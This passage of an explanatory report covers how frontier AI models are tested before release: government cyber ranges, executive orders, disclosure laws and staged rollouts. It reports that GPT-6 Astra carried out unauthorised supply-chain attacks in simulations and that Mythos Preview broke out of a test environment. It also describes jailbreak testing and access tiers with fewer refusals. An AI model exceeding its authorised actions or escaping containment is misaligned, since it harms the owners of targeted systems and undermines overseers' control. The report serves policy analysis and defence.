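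When a committee of British MPs asked about the missing evidence, Anthropic refused to give them the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter of 4 December that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Letting a few independent scientists read the report in a confidential reading room might be a better compromise, because they could check METR's reasoning without publishing Anthropic's methods.

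Security is a stronger reason to limit access from outside the lab. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. If a lab gives several small organisations remote access to an unreleased model, attackers can try to reach the model through any of them.

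Evaluators can reduce that risk by limiting who knows about the work. Under the confidentiality policy METR described in February, only the researchers directly involved know which lab's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). However, this means fewer colleagues can check the results. Working on the lab's own premises and computers protects the model better, but it lets the lab control the tools and records that evaluators depend on.

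Labs also want to release models quickly. Anthropic said the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came at "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". Waiting 20 business days after the final checkpoint would delay a launch by four weeks, which is a long time when competitors are about to release their own models. Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait by building and trying out their tests during training, but they would still need some time with the final checkpoint.

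## Government testing and legal duties before release

Governments also test frontier models, and like private evaluators they mostly depend on the labs' cooperation. Labs do not need official approval to release a model in the United States, Britain or the European Union. American and European laws on releases mainly govern what a lab must publish and which risks it must assess. The US government has also acted outside its testing programmes, most visibly when its export controls led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline.

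### How a government test works

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a research organisation within the government's science and technology department. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set up CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so it may have another name in newer documents.

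A test starts with an agreement between the government and the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar early access in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes these arrangements as voluntary and focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They don't cover personal data, which comes under privacy law.

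The lab then gives the testers access to a checkpoint, and may switch off some safeguards for tests of dangerous skills. The choice of checkpoint can change the result. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, then received a newer checkpoint that did better. The newer checkpoint was the first to complete both of the simulated networks AISI was using at the time.

AISI begins with short exercises that each test one hacking skill, then moves on to whole networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could solve 73% of its expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these a year earlier. Mythos Preview also took over a small simulated company network called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. That attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

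The testers report their findings to the lab, which can fix problems before launch if there is time. AISI can advise a lab to delay a release but has no power to block it. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI published a finding that the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people's systems rely on.

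### The Zero Energy cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or models can attack without harming anyone. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to build. SpecterOps, a security firm that also simulates attacks on OpenAI's systems, helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find.

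*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network with three separately managed sections, for corporate work, administration and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a special computer for administrators. Each model started on a machine loaded with hacking tools, connected to the network but with no account on it. AISI told the model only its goal, which was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research section. Recovering it would give the model control of the Windows computers there.

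| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but an attacker who fails one time in five can try again. The models also had to form and test hypotheses about how the protected services worked, and they built or repaired tools when the existing ones failed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

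Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Most importantly, an error in the range's router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. The results are therefore much better evidence that the models can take over a network once they have a foothold than that they can break in from the internet. But real companies also misconfigure routers, and nobody had planted this flaw for the models to find.

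The range also had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A good security team would have plenty of time to do so during a 15-hour run. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation. AISI also used software updates from before September 2026.

Other features may have made the attack harder than usual. The simulated company had no employees to trick and no forgotten old machines. It also ran everything on its own premises, whereas most companies use cloud services for logging in. Success or failure here may therefore not predict the outcome against a typical company. AISI also notes that the models might have performed better with better tools, more money or a human guide.

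The usual test for OpenAI's Critical safety rating is whether a model could break into many well-protected real systems, and one simulated network can't establish that. But the definition OpenAI published in August also accepts a model that can invent and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy tests this fairly directly, although the router error removed part of the start of the attack. AISI therefore reasonably concludes that its results support the Critical rating, but they support only part of the definition.

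AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what someone could do after stealing the weights or finding a good enough jailbreak, not what an ordinary customer could do.

According to Constantin, AISI tested only a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model with a Critical rating. The public report came out on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. That was too late to influence the release but still useful to defenders, whom the National Cyber Security Centre told to reassess their resilience at once. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) says the institute expects to test other labs' models in future. Until it does, the range can't show whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or just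 the first to solve it.

### The June order and its unpublished framework

The US government tried to set up a more formal process by executive order in June 2026. An early draft would have invited labs to give officials 90 days with a model before its public launch. The Washington Times (2026) reports that companies worried about product delays and about whether they could still share models with allied countries that do their own testing. According to press accounts, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported the order.

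Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed a shorter version on 2 June, less than two weeks later.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model counts. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get early access.

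The law firm King & Spalding describes the government's access window as up to 30 days before public release, but under the order, it is up to 30 days before release to the trusted partners. If those partners then had the model for a month before its public release, the government could have it up to two months before the public. The order sets no minimum, so a lab could give the government access for only a few hours and still be taking part.

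The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that was exceptionally good at biology but poor at hacking would not be covered. CAISI, which also tests for biological and chemical risks, has at most a supporting role, because the order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge and requires them only to consult CAISI's parent body.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. King & Spalding note that the White House had also said on social media that overseeing AI models would be "government overreach". But another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" and pointed out how much it sets up, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window.

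The administration did not publish the resulting framework, so outsiders could not check the terms that companies could agree to. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

### GPT-5.6 and customer-by-customer approval

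OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a limited group of partners, and the government reportedly approved these customers one by one. This comes from press reports about a private process, so it is weaker evidence than the text of the order. If it is accurate, officials had much more power than the order describes, because approving each customer comes close to licensing, even if the lab agreed to it, while helping a lab choose trusted partners is a form of advice.

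It is hard to tell how freely a lab enters such an agreement. A lab can refuse to join a voluntary framework, but the same government can impose export controls, as it did on Fable 5 ten days after the June order. OpenAI may have welcomed the government's help in choosing customers, but it also had good reasons not to risk declining.

This kind of restriction has a sensible purpose. A model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities can help a bank fix its systems or help a criminal break into them, and giving it to the bank first gives the bank some time to fix them. But officials who approve individual customers also decide which banks get that time. A published list of criteria, with a deadline for each decision, would make it much easier to tell whether they were choosing on security grounds.

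### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that break into other systems.
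- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is roughly how banks organise their risk controls, and it would strengthen a lab whose safety staff report only to the executives who want to launch. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord also doesn't require companies to wait for the auditor's opinion before releasing a model, so a company could learn that its controls had failed only after launch.

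The accord had no timetable for two months. A White House task force adopted its charter in October. It had to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) called "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), which quotes Semafor. The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Reuters gives the deadline for the minimum standards as 31 January 2027.

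The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the deadline for settling the standards. An auditor can use that month to learn how a lab works, but a company could choose its auditor first and then help write standards that suit them both. Four weeks is also little time to find people who understand these systems. Because the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, labs that already have embedded evaluators may be able to count them toward the requirement.

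### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

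Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes previously voluntary promises legally binding. If a lab's framework commits it to hold back a model until certain protections are in place, releasing the model early could break the law. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later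 ones.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. All developers of these models must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

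The EU's code of practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused but still has to obey the act. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. It can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim one at launch.

| Rules | Duty to disclose | Duty to assess | Duty to wait | Maximum penalty |
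|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework; a report by each release | As the company's own framework provides | Only if the framework promises it | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | As the company's own framework provides | Only if the framework promises it | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission; documentation | Test for and reduce systemic risks | No prior approval, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
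| EU code of practice | Model report, normally by release | Detailed evaluations, usually including outside ones | Until the company judges the risk acceptable | None of its own; the act's fines apply |

None of these rules requires a company to get outside approval before releasing a model. China, by contrast, requires many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they launch.

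The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in annual turnover up to €600 million. A $1 million fine under California's law would be small for the same company compared with losing a large customer because of a month's delay. California's law probably works more through embarrassment and lawsuits than through fines, since a false or missing report is a specific failure that journalists and plaintiffs can cite.

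The American laws also give companies a reason to promise less, because a company can be punished for breaking the commitments in its framework. This may help explain why OpenAI left the Preparedness Framework's automatic halt out of the document it wrote to comply with California and EU law, though it may have had other reasons. California also lets companies weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

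The state laws may not last in their present form. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a federal system and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### Whether governments should review models

The best argument for government testing is that governments know things the labs don't. An intelligence agency may know which power companies a hostile state has already entered, or which vulnerabilities its hackers are using. It could test whether a model makes those attacks easier. A private evaluator can't run that test, and the government can't safely tell a lab how to run it. Keeping the test classified also stops labs from training their models to pass it, deliberately or by accident.

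Governments can also give every lab's models the same test. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish hacking results, but they use different tasks, tools and numbers of attempts, so readers can't easily compare them. Zero Energy gave three models the same goal and found clear differences between them. If AISI also runs Anthropic's and Google's models through that test, the results will be more useful than three more system cards.

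Secrecy makes a bad decision harder to correct, though. Under the June order, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a lab might learn that its model is covered without learning why. When AISI disclosed its router error in the Zero Energy report, outsiders could adjust their view of the results. A similar error in a classified benchmark could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold without anyone outside the government noticing.

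Political discretion is a more serious problem. The administration was divided over AI, had strong views about particular companies and, if the reports about GPT-5.6 are right, had a say over individual customers. Officials could favour a friendly lab or slow down a troublesome one without giving a reason. Even if they never did, labs would have an incentive to stay on good terms with them, and so might be less willing to publish anything that would embarrass the government.

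Delay also creates security risks. While officials examine a model, defenders who could use it to find flaws in their own systems have to wait, and attackers may be using a rival's model or a stolen one. The June order tries to reduce these risks by telling the cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. But officials could easily leave a small software company out of these measures, even if its code runs in thousands of hospitals.

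Government testing is easier to justify than letting officials approve releases at their discretion. A government can keep its most sensitive test questions secret while publishing the procedure, the time limit and the grounds on which it may object. It could also give the lab written reasons and let an independent body with security clearance hear appeals. The 30-day maximum in the June order is a good start because it prevents a review from continuing indefinitely, but it would be more useful if the rest of the framework were also public.

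## How staged rollouts work

A model can pass every test before launch and still fail once millions of people use it. Labs therefore often release a model to a small group, look for problems, and then give more people access. This limits the damage from a fault only if someone is watching for it and the lab can still undo the release.

### From staff to the public

OpenAI and Anthropic have described parts of the sequence below but have published few rules for when to expand or stop a rollout, so many of the conditions in the last two columns are illustrative.

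| Stage | Who gets in | What the lab measures | What allows expansion | What triggers a halt or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Employees, on monitored systems | Unauthorised actions, damage to internal systems | Good alignment results and working monitors | The model gets around a control |
| Trusted testers | Selected customers and specialists | Usefulness, bugs, harmless requests blocked | Fixes for the serious bugs | A serious new jailbreak |
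| Vetted partners | Organisations whose identity and purpose the lab has checked | Performance on real systems, misuse, account security | Safeguards strong enough for strangers | Access by outsiders, or use for another purpose |
| Small share of users | Perhaps 1%, chosen at random | Complaints, errors and harm, compared with the old version | Results no worse than the old version's | Any leak between accounts, or a clear rise in harm |
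| General release | Anyone who accepts the terms | Misuse, new jailbreaks, incidents | Evidence that looser safeguards or new features are safe | A severe failure with no quick fix |

Even the staff stage can be risky. Before letting employees widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, because it worried that the model might damage the company's own infrastructure. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic later reported that internal use had revealed problems in its safety processes, which the review had evidently missed.

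Trusted testers are often ordinary customers. The payments company Stripe, for example, tried Fable 5 on a 50-million-line codebase before launch. The customer feedback in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is almost entirely about how well the model worked. These customers can tell a lab whether a model is useful and whether the safeguards get in the way, but they have no particular reason to attack it.

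A trial with a small share of users can also miss a fault if the lab measures the wrong thing. OpenAI had to reverse a GPT-4o update that flattered users, which had done well in such a trial because users liked the flattery.

Some faults, such as one user's files appearing in another user's account, should stop a rollout the first time they happen. Others can be detected only by comparing how often they occur in the old and new versions. Suppose 100,000 conversations with the old version lead to 20 complaints about dangerous medical advice, and 100,000 with the new version lead to 60. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the lab should go back to the old version while it investigates. The lab should decide how large an increase would trigger this step before it sees the numbers, because people who have spent months on a launch may explain away a bad result.

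A lab can reverse a rollout most easily if the old model is still running. Anthropic routed flagged requests to Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8, and at launch these included most biology and chemistry questions. It could therefore move a whole subject back to the older model without withdrawing the new one. But no lab can take back leaked personal data or an email that an agent has sent.

### What a lab can hold back

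A lab can stage a release by feature as well as by user. When OpenAI released Astra, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group it called alpha testers, and planned to include other approved defenders later.

Labs usually stage releases by region in response to governments. Google launched Bard in the EU months after its US launch, and when the US government eased its restrictions on Mythos 5, some American organisations regained access to the model before foreign partners.

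Labs can also vary the safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Finally, they can limit how much each person uses the model. For the first week after Fable 5's suspension ended, Anthropic let subscribers on most plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model. A limit like this slows down an attacker who needs thousands of attempts and gives the lab more time to notice the attack.

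Labs also limit use because they are short of computing power, so a gradual launch is not necessarily a sign of caution. Anthropic, for example, rolled out Fable 5 to subscribers in stages in June because it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a lab runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare fault may simply not have come up. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the solution to:

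(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that bound, there could be up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. To lower that number to 30, the lab would need 10 million tests without a failure. It would struggle to run that many realistic tests itself, but it could get 10 million real uses by sending a tenth of those 100 million uses to the new version.

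If a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, the lab has only about a 10% chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests, whereas a million uses in an early stage of the rollout would produce about ten cases. Someone still has to notice them. For example, a user who sees a stranger's chat title may report it, but the stranger won't know that it was exposed.

Real use also creates conditions that testing does not. The ChatGPT data exposure of March 2023 depended on a spike in cancelled requests, which test prompts would not have produced. If OpenAI had first tried its server change on a few machines, the fault would probably have exposed far fewer people's details.

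The calculation is unreliable for attackers because they learn from each failure, so their attempts are not independent. Once one person finds a jailbreak, thousands of others can copy it, and the success rate can jump from almost zero to almost 100% overnight. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic ran an external bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. If each hour were an independent trial, the 3/n rule would put the chance of finding one below 0.3% per hour. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial round of testing.

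Early stages are also a poor way to find attacks. Vetted partners mostly want to use the model for their work, and a patient criminal who finds a jailbreak during a small public stage may save it for the full release. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't stop every universal jailbreak and aims to make the rest slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. A lab should therefore decide whether to expand access partly by measuring how quickly it detects and fixes a new jailbreak, which it can practise with its own red team.

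### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, a model it was not going to sell to the public. The card is 244 pages long, according to *The Deferral Trap*, an article on AI governance. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, so Anthropic stopped the rollout at the stage where only vetted partners had access. It said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, had not required this.

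The partner programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers got a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited use of the model to cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

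In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

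*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly the first month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

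The best check on these numbers comes from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Human experts, mostly from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the high or critical rating, so the model often overstated how serious the flaws were.

Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the open-source projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 by 22 May. Many of the reports were recent, and some fixes may have gone uncounted, but several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, so a head start of a few days would have achieved little. Glasswing's first partners had about nine weeks before Anthropic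 released a Mythos-class model to the public.

### The launch-day breach

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private Discord chat got around the restriction on access to the model, Bloomberg reported. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). About two weeks later they reportedly still had access, though they had not used it for cyberattacks.

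Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its restricted Mythos model through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, said the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His conclusion that China must already have the model is a guess, but his point about numbers is sound. Even with a list of only 50 organisations, the lab has to secure access for every employee and contractor who can reach the model. It should give each person a separate login and require it, so that nobody can get in just by guessing the model's address. If an unexplained user appears at this stage, the lab should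 halt any expansion until it knows how that person got in.

### One model, two levels of safeguards

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. It repeated on 2 June that it had yet to develop them. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Anthropic had been working on them for months and may well have finished in that last week. But it hadn't set a measurable standard in either earlier announcement, so outsiders couldn't tell what had changed in those seven days.

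Anthropic described its solution as a way to release the model "both safely and quickly". The public got Fable 5, which had a wide safety margin, while Glasswing partners could move to Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cyber ones. This is better than a single list of trusted customers, because biologists don't need help with cyberattacks.

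The release also affected privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, even when businesses used them through another company's cloud. It promised not to train on this data and to log every time a person looked at it. Anthropic has a good security reason to keep the data, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. But a hospital or law firm may have chosen its supplier because the supplier didn't keep any data.

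Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a possible compromise, a planned system that would automatically monitor prompts and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic still offers the latest Mythos model only to vetted organisations, but security teams and life scientists can now apply through verification programmes.

### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it a week after the Mythos Preview announcement. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who could prove they were defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

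OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. But according to its help page, approval also depends on factors such as the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which seems to leave OpenAI judging who is important enough.

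In August, OpenAI divided its access programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the separate classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests, but the model keeps its trained refusals. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse much less. OpenAI tested how often each version would answer advanced requests, such as ones asking how to bypass a login.

| Access | Advanced requests completed |
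|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On this test, the main change in behavior is between the Blue and Red tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the example of a request for a program that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts its browser cookies. Sol refuses with either kind of access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complies. A thief would want the same program, so the main protection at the Red tier is knowing who the user is and watching what they do. OpenAI requires legal attestations, monitors use, and since September has required individual account holders to log in with a physical security key.

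Stricter vetting can also lock out honest users. OpenAI apologised for an error that disrupted some members' access and told those it had emailed to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain it. Losing access could be serious for someone responding to a break-in. Vetted programmes need a quick way to appeal, ideally one that doesn't depend on an automated email.

OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of businesses first so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that users complained about the wait, and that Sam Altman apologised and promised wider access soon. Other paying customers were due to get the model a few days after the first group. Given how long patches take, that gap was probably more useful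 for catching faults in Astra than for fixing other software.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and releases that can't be reversed

A lab that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these controls. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them, and the lab can't suspend those users, update the classifiers or return them to an older version.

The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in two steps. It made the model available through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. It published them that day, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they were on Hugging Face. In the 12 days between the two steps, Moonshot could still have corrected or withdrawn the model.

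Before either step, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%.

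Removing the material was sensible, because users can remove a classifier but can't switch off knowledge filtering. Even so, the released model is more than twice as successful on this test as the one it replaced. Moonshot defends the release by saying it didn't want to exceed what freely available models could already do, and by its own measurement a rival open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7%. But if every lab compares itself with the best open model, that limit will rise whenever one of them is less careful.

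The 12-day gap was also of limited use to outside testers. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until it published the weights. People with ordinary access also couldn't test how cheaply further training would restore the missing hacking skills, which is probably the most important question about this kind of release. Independent researchers could try it only once everyone else could too. A lab that plans to publish weights should first give them to a few outside testers, and publish only after those testers have tried to undo its safeguards.

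Government testers found that the safeguards on the earlier Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to the news site TechInformed.

### Objections to staged release

The early stages of a rollout are meant to find faults that the lab missed, so there is some truth in the objection that the lab is testing an unfinished product on the public. OpenAI replies that it learns most by putting systems into the world carefully and improving them. Rare accidents support this reply, because a staged rollout can reveal a fault before it harms many people. If a fault affects one use in 100,000, a lab that catches it after a million uses has harmed about ten people, while a lab that releases to everyone at once might harm 1,000 in the first 100 million uses.

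The case for staged rollouts is much weaker for faults that the lab could have found by itself. For example, OpenAI could have discovered without the public's help that people would misunderstand a checkbox that made their chats searchable. The case also doesn't address harm to people who never agreed to take part, such as someone whose bank is attacked with a new model's help. Labs should finish the tests they know how to run, tell users when they are in a trial, and start with uses where a mistake is easy to undo.

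The other main objection is that early access favours the chosen firms. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were in both Glasswing and Daybreak, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets such companies build its models into products they sell. Small security companies without access have to compete with these firms. Lindner also worries that smaller businesses in general will struggle to keep up with AI-assisted attacks. Choosing partners by how many people an attack on them could affect makes this worse, because it nearly always favours large organisations.

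Much of the benefit of a staged rollout such as Glasswing reaches people outside it. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who updates the browser is safer. Anthropic also scanned open-source code that small companies use and gave $4 million to groups that secure it. But a fix to Firefox does nothing for a regional hospital with its own badly written booking system, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced tools.

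Brief early access for the makers of widely shared software is easier to defend than a long head start for a fixed list of large companies. Labs could choose early users more fairly by publishing their criteria and reserving places for small organisations. Fair selection matters even more when a government has a say in it, as one reportedly did over GPT-5.6's first customers. Publishing the model's weights would end the favouritism, but it would also give the model to attackers.

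Some critics think the caution is mainly publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the restricted launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, and Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The researcher David Bau (2026) disagrees. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, he argues that GPT-2's danger was speculative and OpenAI had little to lose by waiting, whereas Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment and Anthropic was giving up sales.

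Bau's argument is stronger because Mozilla's 271 fixes are hard to explain as marketing, even though Anthropic still charged for the model and the publicity surely helped.

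## How launch deadlines and competition affect the review

When a review runs late, a lab can still meet its launch date by giving testers less time, having them test an earlier checkpoint, dropping some tests, accepting a weaker result, or finishing the work after launch. There is public evidence of all five of these, but it rarely proves that a deadline or a rival was the cause, because labs don't publish their discussions about launch dates.

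### Shorter testing at OpenAI

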